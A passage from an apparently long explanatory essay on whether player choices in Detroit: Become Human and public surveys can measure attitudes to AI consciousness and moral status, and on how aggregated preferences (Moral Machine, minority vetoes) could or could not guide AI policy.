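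The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs regular online consultations on AI, asked a similar question. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that 36.3 per cent of 1,023 people had experienced moments when an AI seemed genuinely "conscious or understanding". Someone who felt understood by an AI but never suspected it was conscious could truthfully answer yes. Agnew also describes a sharp cultural divide, with people in Arabic-speaking regions rejecting AI consciousness and those in Southern Europe more open to it. About 1,000 people across some 70 countries averages about 15 per country, which is too few for reliable national figures, although CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe.

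The two studies' results for Arabic speakers could both be right, even though Egyptians were among those who found the chatbot relatively humanlike. An Egyptian might think that a chatbot writes like a person but reject, perhaps on religious grounds, the idea that it is conscious. Anyone who treated "humanlike" and "conscious" as the same attitude would get opposite impressions of Egypt from the two studies.

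Whether a question is about the present or the future also matters. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* reports a study of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Views on whether AI is conscious now differed by country, but expectations for the future were more similar. Chloe's questionnaire in *Detroit* is about the future, so it could miss national differences in what people think of current systems.

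There is better evidence that people in different countries connect moral status with similar traits. *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures* (2024) covers 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, moral standing was most strongly related to an entity's perceived capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. People who share this principle could still disagree about AI's moral status because they disagree about whether AI can feel.

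### What an android stands for

Results from a commercial game are harder to compare across countries than survey results, because price, access and local taste affect who plays. A new game might cost a few hours' pay in one country and several days' pay in another, where its players will tend to be unusually well off. In some countries, few people may own the right console, or the game may not be on sale at all. A game about androids may attract a broad audience where story-driven games are popular, but sell mainly to science-fiction fans elsewhere.

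Differences in who plays a game can create a gap between countries' results even if public opinion is the same. If 60 per cent of the public in each of two countries would free an android, but the figure among players is 8 points higher in one country and 4 points lower in the other, the game's statistics will show 68 and 56 per cent.

Translators and designers also change what players respond to. A Japanese translator has to decide how formally an android speaks to its owner, which English leaves much more open, and this choice could make the android seem more like a friend or a servant. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested different chatbot designs on 2,400 people in six countries. Humanlike features tended to raise trust among Brazilians, but one humanlike version lowered it among Japanese participants. These exploratory results suggest that the same character design may affect people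 differently in different countries.

The story may be the hardest part of a game to transfer between countries. *Detroit* borrows heavily from the history of slavery and civil rights in the United States. Androids ride in a separate section at the back of the bus, Markus can lead peaceful marches for their freedom, and Kara tries to escape to Canada, as many enslaved people once did. An American player who supports the androids may be expressing a view about racial equality, and might feel uncomfortable choosing anything else. Another American may resent the comparison and refuse to support them.

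Players elsewhere may see other parallels. The androids' separate seats could remind a South African of apartheid, and players in other countries of colonial rule, caste or badly treated migrant workers. A player who recognises none of these may see only a story about machines. If support for the androids were higher in the United States than in Japan, we could not tell whether Americans cared more about AI or were responding to their own history.

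A studio could investigate this by showing players in each country one of two versions of a scene, one in which an android asks for freedom and one in which a human does. As in the trust game, comparing the versions would remove the effect of any national habit that influenced both equally. It would not remove the effect of associations that apply only to the android, so the studio would also need a version without the references to civil rights.

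*Detroit*'s questionnaire records only the country each answer came from. With that, we can describe the players who answered in each country and keep the largest markets from dominating an international average. If most of these players in almost every country gave the same answer, we could also conclude that the majority did not depend on one translation or one national history, although it would still be a majority of players rather than of the public.

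Grouping people by country can also hide differences within a country. PsyPost describes a survey of 675 university students in Canada in which those of East Asian descent were more open to emotional connections with chatbots than those of European descent. *Detroit*'s questionnaire would have recorded both groups as Canadian.

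## Whether game choices predict attitudes and behaviour outside the game

Game choices would reveal little about attitudes to AI if players who free an android think and act the same way outside the game as players who don't, even if the players were a perfect sample of the public. To test for a difference directly, researchers need to know what each person chose for an AI character and what the same person later thought or did about real AI.

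No published study appears to have linked records of players' choices in a game to measures of their attitudes to AI outside it. Arrambide and colleagues came close by interviewing players of *Detroit: Become Human* and giving them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. But that questionnaire measures how much people care about general values, such as preventing harm and respecting authority, and has no questions about AI.

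### What playing does to attitudes

The most relevant experiments test whether playing *Detroit* changes what people think about AI. *From Pixels to Principles* (Boch, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports two of them. Neither compares players who treated androids well with players who treated them badly, so they can't show whether choices in the game predict attitudes.

In the first experiment, 35 students at an Irish college played as the android Kara for at least 15 minutes. Before and after playing, they answered five questions from the game's own questionnaire. A yes scored 2, "don't know" 1 and no 0, except on the question about technology as a threat, where the scoring was reversed. The average score for whether machines could one day develop consciousness rose from 1.06 to 1.29, equivalent to eight students moving one step, for instance from "no" to "don't know". Willingness to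 let an android look after one's children rose more, from 0.54 to 1.11. Kara spends much of the game looking after a child. Answers to the other three questions did not change significantly.

Boch links the change on consciousness to a chapter that only 18 of the students played, because the change was statistically significant only in that group. But the published averages imply that the other 17 changed just as much, so there is no sign that this chapter made the difference. The 18 rose from 1.00 to 1.22, or four steps in total, and the remaining four steps must have come from the other 17. The experiment also can't show how much answers would have changed without the game, because every student played some part of it.

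The second experiment, with 50 people at an English university, is more informative about empathy. Everyone first did household chores as Kara. Half then rescued the girl Alice from her violent father, and the other half helped Kara and Alice find shelter for the night. The rescuers felt a deeper emotional connection with Kara and expected to be more upset if she died. They were also more open to androids as companions and romantic partners. But the groups did not differ significantly in their views on how androids should be treated or how much autonomy they should have.

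Participants then met an android in virtual reality and decided how much of an imaginary £100 to give it to invest. The two groups gave similar amounts. They also judged a story about a shipwreck in which either a man or an android pushes the other back into the water to drown. The rescue group was more likely to call the android guilty of a crime for drowning the man, but no more likely to call the man guilty for drowning the android. Sympathy for Kara was associated with holding androids responsible, but not with wanting to protect them. These differences may have existed before anyone played, because the researchers put people with more experience of *Detroit* in the rescue group.

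Kindness to a machine can also come before the belief that it has a mind. In their paper on the fictional AI assistant Corion, Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which imagining people treating a robot kindly led participants to attribute more of a mind to it. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that people saw a physical robot as more human after playing games with it. Someone who frees an android out of curiosity might likewise decide afterwards that androids matter, if only to make sense of what they did. A researcher who measured attitudes only after the game would find that people who freed the android cared more about AI, and could easily mistake this effect of the choice for its cause.

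If playing raised everyone's concern by the same amount, choices could still show which players cared most, but they would overestimate concern among people who had never played. Many players may not change at all, however. According to CGMagazine, 83 per cent of the reviewers and YouTubers who answered the game's questionnaire before release said that no moment in the game had resonated with them personally.

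### Comparing 71 per cent with 35 per cent

Without linked records, the best available check is to compare totals for players and the public. The player figures come from the GamingPH copy of the *Detroit* results, and the public figures from the census-matched sample that Pauketat and colleagues recruited for the AIMS survey in 2024.

| | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detroit* players, 2018: machines could one day develop consciousness | 71% | 13% | 16% |
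| American adults, 2024: sentient AI is possible | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Players were 36 points more likely than the public to say yes, 12 points less likely to say no and 24 points less likely to be unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 85 per cent of players and 58 per cent of the public said yes, which narrows the gap to 26 points (calculated before rounding). The gap has at least five possible causes.

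Chloe's question is about consciousness, which she doesn't define, whereas the AIMS question is about sentience, defined as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. This difference could matter a great deal, because someone who thinks machines could be conscious but not sentient could consistently answer yes to Chloe's question and no to the AIMS question.

The answer options matter too, as the 2023 survey results in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) illustrate. When respondents could choose "not sure", 38 per cent thought AI could be sentient at some point and 24 per cent thought it never could. The survey also asked them to guess how many years it would take. They could enter a number or choose "already" or "never", but "not sure" was not an option. Only 10 per cent chose "never", and the other 90 per cent gave answers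 implying that sentient AI exists or will exist. Many of those answers were no doubt guesses, but the jump from 38 to 90 per cent within one survey is larger than the gap between players and the public.

Six years also passed between the two sets of answers, and ChatGPT was released during that time. AIMS began in 2021, so it has no data on what the public thought in 2018. The gap in 2018 would have been larger than 36 points if experience with chatbots has since made people more open to machine minds, and smaller if it has made them more sceptical.

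The respondents also differed. The players came from many countries, had chosen a game about androids, and seem to have been less religious. When Chloe asked whether they believed in God, 45 per cent said no and 37 per cent said yes, whereas only 22 per cent of the AIMS sample described themselves as atheist, agnostic or having no religion. This comparison is rough, because belief is not the same as affiliation. But the AIMS researchers' second sample, from the Prolific website, was also less religious than the census-matched one, and slightly more of its members (41 per cent) thought sentient AI was possible.

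Finally, players were answering an android who seems conscious, often partway through a story about conscious androids. Playing raised the share of yes answers by 23 points if all eight steps in Boch's first experiment were from "don't know" to "yes", and not at all if they were all from "no" to "don't know". The android interviewer may matter less than the story. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 167 undergraduates watched either a human or a robot ask them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46 per cent said they would sign, and it made no difference who asked.

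Any of these causes might explain much of the gap, and they could also partly cancel out. To separate them, researchers could survey players and a representative panel in the same month, giving each person one of the two wordings at random. If 65 per cent of the panel answered yes to Chloe's question, most of the gap would be due to the wording. If only 38 per cent did, the players or the setting would be responsible. Asking some players by email before they started the game would help to isolate the effect of the setting.

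### What representative surveys find

The comparison so far concerns what machines could be. In 2023, the AIMS researchers asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements about what humans would owe machines. The statements referred to AI in general in one survey and to sentient AI in another.

| Statement | Agree for all AI | Agree for sentient AI |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves respect | 56% | 71% |
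| I support welfare standards to protect it | 43% | 58% |
| Reprogramming it without its consent is wrong | 30% | 45% |
| I support giving it legal rights | 27% | 38% |

*Detroit*'s androids have feelings, so the column for sentient AI is the fairer comparison. Keeping Chloe means erasing her memory, which is closest to reprogramming her without consent. Fewer than half of American adults thought that wrong as a general rule, yet a large majority of players let Chloe go. We therefore can't infer from the players' choice that most people think such reprogramming is generally wrong.

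Respondents also rated how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI video game characters came last, averaging 2.46. Human-like companion robots averaged 3.34, second only to exact digital copies of human brains. Chloe is a video game character who portrays a human-like companion robot, and the survey defined neither category. A rating of her could therefore depend on whether people thought of the character on the screen or the android in the story.

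Between 2021 and 2023, the average rating of how far AI has feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100, and moral concern rose for every kind of AI except video game characters. The share of people who thought some AI was already sentient changed little, from 19 per cent in 2023 to 17 per cent in 2024.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024, but a second survey in 2023 put it at 69.5 per cent. The two 2023 surveys, taken within months of each other, therefore differed by about as much as the 2021 and 2024 surveys. The second survey contained more questions about risks to humans, which may have affected the answers.

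In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024, 30 per cent that it would by 2034 and 60 per cent that it would by 2100. The median respondent said they would need to be 67 per cent confident that an AI had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. A person with these typical views could, without contradiction, free an android in *Detroit* and give today's chatbots no moral consideration.

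The public was largely divided on whether the welfare of AI with subjective experience deserves protection for its own sake, which is the question closest to moral status. Support for protecting such AI was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

The two surveys found very different levels of support for bans. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31 per cent agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience and 41 per cent disagreed. Later the same year, 66 per cent of AIMS respondents supported a ban on sentient AI. The results differ partly because Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral option, while AIMS did not and excluded people with no opinion from its percentages. Among those who took a side in the Dreksler survey, support was 43 per cent, still 23 points lower than in AIMS. A game's statistics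 could therefore match one representative survey and contradict another.

### Hypothetical choices that matched real votes

Researchers studying immigration have checked hypothetical choices against real ones. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens, and voters received an official description of each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, described hypothetical applicants to a representative sample from the same population. They then compared how strongly characteristics such as country of origin affected support in the survey and in the referendums.

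The survey results matched the referendum votes well, but some survey designs matched them better than others. Respondents saw the applicants in either a short written description (a vignette) or a table of characteristics (a conjoint design), and judged them one at a time or two side by side. The paired conjoint design produced results closest to those of the referendums, probably because comparing two applicants line by line makes people pay more attention to the details.

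*International climate adaptation assistance*, a study of Swiss support for climate aid, cites validation research as showing that conjoint experiments closely replicate the results of popular votes. The naturalisation study supports a narrower conclusion, because it compared the effects of applicants' characteristics, and an experiment can estimate those effects accurately while overestimating how many people will vote yes. It therefore gives more support to Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment on which features of an AI increase moral concern than to a single percentage from a game.

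The Swiss survey also had the advantage of closely matching the decision it was meant to predict, with much the same population, information and question. Closely matched measures can predict individual votes too. In a pretest for *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, a study of other Swiss referendums, people's voting intentions correlated at 0.81 with their votes, which means that intentions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in votes.

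Most players will never make a decision about real AI that resembles a game choice about an android. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the outcome or face a high personal risk. Someone willing to free a sentient chatbot, for example, has no obvious way to do so. If a referendum on AI welfare were held, researchers could give a sample of voters a game scene and a paired conjoint experiment beforehand, then see which better predicted their votes.

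### How unreliable measures limit a correlation

Even if concern for AI fully determined people's choices in a game and their answers to a questionnaire, random error in the two measures would keep them from correlating perfectly. The highest correlation we could expect is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

Suppose a single game choice has a reliability of 0.30 and a good attitude scale has a reliability of 0.89. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has published the reliability of a choice about an android. The correlation between the choice and the scale could then be at most √(0.30 × 0.89), or about 0.52, so the choice could account for at most 27 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores. If a study found a correlation of 0.26, the correlation between the underlying attitudes would be about 0.5.

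Combining several choices makes the measure more reliable, which raises the highest correlation it can have with attitudes and behaviour outside the game. If *k* choices measure the same attitude and each has reliability *r*, their total has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Choices combined | Reliability of the total | Highest expected correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
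| 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The choices also need to divide players. If 950 out of 1,000 people free an android, the choice separates them from the other 50 but doesn't distinguish among the 950, who may range from mildly sympathetic to passionately concerned. Scenes in which helping the android puts the player at a disadvantage in the game would probably be more useful, because fewer people would make the same choice.

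Accounting for unreliability when interpreting a weak correlation doesn't make the choices better predictors. A studio that recorded one unreliable choice per player still couldn't tell which players were likely to support protections for AI.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would start with a representative panel rather than a game's existing customers. The researchers would lend equipment to panel members who don't own any.

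1. Several weeks before anyone plays, measure attitudes to real AI with a well-tested scale. Mix the questions with others on unrelated subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose.
2. Randomly assign most participants to a game with about ten decisions about AI characters, along with similar decisions about human characters. Assign the rest to a game of the same length without any AI.
3. With participants' consent, link the telemetry to their survey answers, and count only the first choice in each scene.
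4. Repeat the attitude scale a week later and again after three months.
5. Have an apparently unconnected team offer everyone a real choice that costs money, such as giving up part of a fee to stop the deletion of an AI assistant's records. Include a similar choice about something that nobody thinks can feel.

The group that played the other game would show how much attitudes change without any androids. Measuring attitudes before play would show whether people who free androids already cared more about AI or came to care more after playing. Comparing players' treatment of androids with their treatment of human characters would show whether their choices reflected more than a habit of being kind in games.

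The researchers would then test whether adding choices about androids to each person's earlier attitudes and treatment of human characters improved predictions of the costly choice. They should develop the prediction formula with half of the participants and test it on the other half, since a formula can fit the people it came from by chance. If the android choices added nothing, a short questionnaire would predict the costly choice equally well without the game.

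A study needs far fewer players if it combines several game choices. Suppose the true correlation between concern in the game and concern outside it is 0.2. With the reliabilities assumed above, a single game choice would have an expected correlation of about 0.10 with the attitude scale, and the study would need about 730 players for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Combining ten choices would raise the expected correlation to about 0.17, and about 270 players would be enough.

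Behaviour would be harder to predict than questionnaire answers if the researchers observed only one real decision. If that decision also had a reliability of 0.30, the ceiling on the correlation would be 0.49 even with ten game choices. Participants should therefore face several decisions that require some sacrifice, on different days. For example, they could choose whether to donate to research on AI welfare or to another cause, or whether to do a dull task themselves to spare an AI from abusive messages.

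## From choice data to policy and the values set for AI systems

Even if a careful study found that choices in a game predict how people treat real AI, a legislature or an AI developer would still have to combine millions of conflicting choices into one rule, and would need a reason to let those choices decide the matter. Researchers have worked on both problems using data from the Moral Machine website. Its dilemmas are about people and pets, so their findings apply to AI moral status only by analogy.

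### How millions of choices become one rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that can choose between outcomes no visitor to the website saw. They argue that ethicists have not agreed on the correct principles, so a machine could follow an approximation of society's views instead. They intended the system as a last resort, for cases where a car can't avoid an accident and no law determines what it should do.

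The method has four steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The data came from 1,303,778 visitors, who made 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes, or about 14 each. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many people of each type would die.
2. Model each visitor. The model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score for each outcome. If two outcomes have equal scores, the visitor has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either. If one leads by a full point, the chance of choosing it is 84 per cent. The software finds the weights that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.
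3. Average the weights of all visitors.
4. In a new case, score each option with the average weights and pick the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most of the common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would pick this same option, so the car's designers don't have to argue about which of those rules to use.

A small example with invented weights shows what the method can do.

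| | Weight for saving a person | Weight for saving a pet |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Cara | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If a car can save either one person or three pets, it saves the person, whose weight of 1.0 exceeds the pets' total of 0.9. With four pets, the total rises to 1.2 and the car saves the pets. Ann would still have saved the person, and she may think that no number of pets is worth a human life. Because the model adds up the pets' weights, it can't represent that view unless her weight for a pet is zero or less. A similar rule for AI would be riskier, since software is easy to copy. If a chatbot had any positive weight, enough copies of it would outweigh a person.

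Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step by comparing its decisions with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. So averaging loses little information, but the test doesn't show that the individual models match the real visitors or that the decisions are right. In simulations with ten features, models based on 30 comparisons per voter picked the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time. Each real visitor supplied about half as many comparisons for more than twice as many features. Later work improved the models by assuming that people's weights resemble one another.

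Researchers in Pittsburgh put the same approach to a more promising use when they worked with the charity 412 Food Rescue on deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These people understood the decision and would be affected by it. Players choosing an android's fate usually have no such connection to any decision about real AI.

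### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging people's weights gives each person equal influence, but a minority can still win less than its share of disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified population of two groups in which the members of each group agree with one another.

Suppose 80 per cent of people care only about making AI convenient for humans and 20 per cent care only about preventing distress in AI. The majority gives convenience a weight of 1 and preventing distress a weight of 0, and the minority does the reverse. A developer uses the average weights, 0.8 for convenience and 0.2 for preventing distress, to choose between two designs. When one design is more convenient and the other causes less distress, the minority gets its way only if the difference in distress is more than four times the difference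 in convenience. If every mix of differences is equally likely, that happens in about 16 per cent of disputes.

Feffer and colleagues treat each group's weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between the arrows, which is 90 degrees in this example. In their formula, the share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

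| Angle between the groups | Cases in which they disagree | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 6% | 26% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A minority therefore loses most heavily when it disagrees most with everyone else. If a fifth of the public thought AI mattered a great deal and the rest held nearly opposite priorities, the majority would decide almost every case.

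The minority does even worse if people exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view, because the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's efforts. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such exaggeration reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because they were not setting rules for actual cars. Players would have a reason if they knew that a game's statistics would guide legislation, and so would any company or campaign group able to organise them.

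Averaging is still better for the minority than an ordinary vote on each case, in which the 20 per cent would lose every time. Following one randomly chosen person's preferences would give the minority exactly a 20 per cent chance of deciding and remove the incentive to exaggerate. But few people would accept leaving an important moral question to chance, and Feffer and colleagues don't recommend this method as a general solution. They think people with conflicting values also need ways to discuss them.

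### Voting on what to rule out

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) asks which options society should permit, rather than which one should win. Each person ranks the options and marks those they find acceptable. The result is a list of permitted options, which might include all of them or none, and somebody else later chooses from it. An option can be left off the list because too few people accept it, because it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or because a clearly better one is available.

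To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the share of other options they all prefer to it is greater than 100 per cent minus the group's share of the population.

Suppose 100 people consider ten possible rules for AI companions, one of which would let companies sell companions that beg users not to leave. Seventy-five people find this rule acceptable and 25 don't, so it would pass an ordinary vote. The 25 can block it if they all prefer the same eight other rules to it, because the share of rules they prefer (80 per cent) is larger than the share of people outside their group (75 per cent).

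Used alone, this veto can let through options that hardly anyone wants if their opponents agree on few better ones. Dong and colleagues therefore favour a version that compares the number of people who oppose an option with the number who accept it. In the example, the ratio is 25 to 75, or 33 per cent, so the opponents need to agree on only seven better rules. If more people oppose an option than accept it, the opponents can always block it.

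CoVal, one of the datasets used to test these methods, covers 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, simple majority approval produced at least one response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, the proportional veto alone produced a response that fewer than half of the people approved. The favoured version avoided both problems. With the Moral Machine data, majority approval never overrode a minority in this sense, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers inferred approval from models of 137 visitors instead of asking them.

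A veto over what AI companies may do is attractive when some people regard a practice as cruel and others see nothing wrong with it, but its strength depends on who writes the list of options. If a company added five slight variations on the begging companion, the 25 opponents would object to six of the 15 rules, but the proportional veto would let them block only the three they disliked most. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer truthfully, and leave strategic answers to future work.

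### Whether preferences should guide policy

These methods all assume that people's choices should count. Several critics of the Moral Machine disagree, including Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a letter to *Nature*. The philosopher John Harris is harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), where he objects to finding out what the public prefers and programming cars accordingly. In his view, public morality develops over a long time through history, art and experience, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine site give thoughtless answers "as if playing a computer game". Data from *Detroit* or *Mass Effect* would come from people who actually are playing one.

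In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, the Moral Machine's creators defend a more modest use of the results. They acknowledge that a preference can be widespread without making for wise or just policy. But they argue that officials who plan to reject a popular preference need to know it is popular, so that they can explain their decision and prepare for opposition.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, also think Harris goes too far. Democratic legislatures change the law partly in response to what the public wants, so a conflict between a preference and current law doesn't discredit the preference. Experts can't easily claim a monopoly on moral judgement either, because research has not found that professional philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues make an exception when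 a majority votes against an identifiable minority. If a population that is 70 per cent elderly votes to save the elderly over the young, the result may reflect little more than the voters' ages.

This defence works better for a well-designed survey than for game statistics. A player who has spent ten hours with an android may have thought about it for much longer than someone answering a questionnaire. But the game's writers decided what the player would think about, and they did so to tell a good story.

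### Why a dilemma makes a poor test of ethics

Developers could also use choice data as a benchmark, scoring an AI system by how often it makes the same choice as most people. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, considers this a misuse of moral dilemmas. An image classifier can be right or wrong about whether a photograph shows a cat, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no obvious right answer. They compare reactions to similar cases to find out which differences matter to people. A high score on such a benchmark therefore shows only that a system agrees with the majority, whose choices may or may not be ethical.

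Someone who believes that there are no moral facts beyond human attitudes might answer that agreement with those attitudes is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it doesn't address the problem, which is that researchers often present such scores as measures of ethical behaviour when they measure social acceptability. A company could then advertise its product as ethical. A developer can avoid this error by describing the score as a measure of social acceptability.

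In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the dilemmas pose the wrong question. They are about what a car should do once, whereas "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Many people would save a baby over an elderly person in a single accident, but if every car followed that rule, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park full of children. Similarly, a rule of swerving onto the pavement to spare pedestrians in the road would make it safer to walk in the road. Jaques would rather ask what kind of world a rule would create, which brings up options that the dilemmas leave out, such as better crossings and guardrails.

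Jaques's argument also applies to a choice about an android. A player can free Chloe because she asks, but a law that freed any AI that asked would change how companies build AI. Some companies would train their systems never to ask, and campaigners or pranksters could write simple programs that constantly output the request. The law would then free systems for producing certain sentences, whether or not they had any feelings.

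This objection doesn't rule out using choice data about policies. Researchers could tell people that one driving program would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists a year and another would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists, then ask which they would allow. A strategy game could let players set rules for a society of androids and watch the consequences over several decades. Players would then be judging a rule, although the designers would still have chosen its consequences.

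### From what people prefer to what is right

Information about what people prefer cannot by itself establish what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that "values" can mean either what people want or what ethics requires. Researchers can study the first by observation, but inferring the second from it without a further premise commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. For example, the fact that most people cheat a little doesn't make cheating acceptable.

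Adding the premise that machines should reflect human preferences would make the argument logically valid, but that premise is false as a general rule, because people have widely accepted slavery and racism. Designers who leave out such preferences are applying an ethical principle of their own, which they ought to state and defend. Kim and colleagues make this point about the Moral Machine, whose designers left race out of the dilemmas. In their view, the omission makes the results a less accurate picture of a culture's preferences, and the remaining preferences still lack an ethical justification.

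They see no fallacy in treating the data simply as a summary of preferences. Facts about people can also help to apply a principle that has a separate justification. Suppose a developer accepts that it should not deceive its users. Whether an AI companion's expressions of pain deceive users depends partly on what users take those expressions to mean, so the developer needs survey data to apply the principle well.

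### The German commission's rules

In 2016 the German government appointed a commission of experts to write ethical rules for automated driving, and the commission published them in 2017. The rules can be compared with the choices of visitors to the Moral Machine.

| Question | Visitors' preference | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Spared humans more often, by 58 points | Put human life first and accept harm to animals |
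| More or fewer lives | Spared the larger group more often, by 51 points | Do not offset victims against one another, though programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable |
| Young or old | Spared the young more often, by 49 points | Never distinguish by age |
| High or low social status | Spared high status more often, by 35 points | Never distinguish by personal features |
| Fit or unfit | Spared the fit more often, by 16 points | Never distinguish by physical condition |
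| Women or men | Spared women more often, by 12 points | Never distinguish by gender |

The commission and the public agree on putting people before animals and partly agree on saving the greater number of people, but they disagree about every personal characteristic. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* describes the preferences for women, executives and fit people as troubling, and few policymakers would want to defend killing a homeless person to save an executive.

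Part of the disagreement comes from the method, since the website didn't let visitors ask for equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, a large majority sided with the commission on gender, fitness and status. Majorities in both of their studies also wanted cars to ignore age, but in a later, much smaller study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, only 41 per cent chose a concrete rule that did so. A government that adopts the commission's position on age should therefore expect to have to explain it. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but regrets that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

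### Why moral status is different

Apart from the pets, everyone who might die in a Moral Machine dilemma belongs to a group that could take part in the poll. A vote on AI moral status excludes the AI systems that might be harmed. In the analysis by Feffer and colleagues, a minority with no votes wins no disputes. AI systems would do better than that only to the extent that some humans voted on their behalf. Under the rules for collective consent, only humans could use the veto.

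Excluded groups have good reason to distrust such votes. About two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a 1959 referendum rejected votes for women in national elections, and about two-thirds accepted them in 1971. Women's claim to a vote was just as good in 1959, so the first result showed only what the men thought. The comparison with AI is limited, because women could argue for themselves and nobody doubted that they had interests and opinions, whereas people do doubt that AI systems have any.

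Giving AI systems a vote wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer could train a model to vote in the company's interest and then run a million copies. Human representatives could speak for AI, as guardians do for small children, but they would need a way to find out what was good for it.

Paulo and colleagues note that constitutional rights normally limit what a majority can do to a minority. AI systems have no such rights unless people grant them, so they lack this protection in the case where the majority has the most to gain from denying that anyone is harmed.

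Sentience raises a further difficulty because it is a matter of fact. Harris compares polling people about ethics to deciding whether the world is flat by asking what they would like the answer to be. The comparison is contentious for ethics, but it fits sentience well, because whether a system can suffer does not depend on how many people believe it can.

People's preferences still matter for other parts of the decision. In the earlier test of whether *p* × *w* exceeds *c*, evidence about the system should determine *p*, the chance that it can feel, and scientists and philosophers can assess that evidence better than most players. Ordinary people know a great deal about the cost, *c*, because they would pay the higher prices or lose the service. Philosophers can check whether arguments about *w*, how much the AI's feelings matter, are consistent, but they have no special authority to impose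 an answer. A single percentage from a game combines all three, so a government can't tell from it which part of its policy the public disagrees with.

The democratic case for consulting people is strongest when a law would bind everyone. Citizens would pay for its enforcement and might go to prison for breaking it, so they have a claim to be heard even if experts know more about machine minds. A law that most people thought absurd would also be hard to enforce. The philosopher David Miller, whom Paulo and colleagues cite, holds that a theory of justice should be tested partly against people's everyday beliefs about justice. These are good reasons to require public consent before a law takes effect, but they don't make that consent evidence that the law correctly identifies who can suffer.

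### What lawmakers and developers have relied on

American states have mostly acted to rule out legal rights for AI. Idaho's legislature did so in 2022 and Utah's in 2024, in laws that also deny legal personhood to animals and features of the landscape. Such laws don't settle moral status, because legal personhood doesn't depend on having feelings. Companies are legal persons, and dogs, which have feelings and some legal protection, are not. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient. If it passed, it would determine how Ohio's courts treat AI without affecting whether any system has feelings.

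Some developers have taken precautions without waiting for legislation. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have welfare that matters. It cited the models' behaviour in tests, including apparent distress, but said it was highly uncertain about their moral status. Later that year it committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) of its publicly released models. Both measures placed little burden on the company, so it could justify them even at a low probability *p* that the models have moral status, without claiming that the public agreed.

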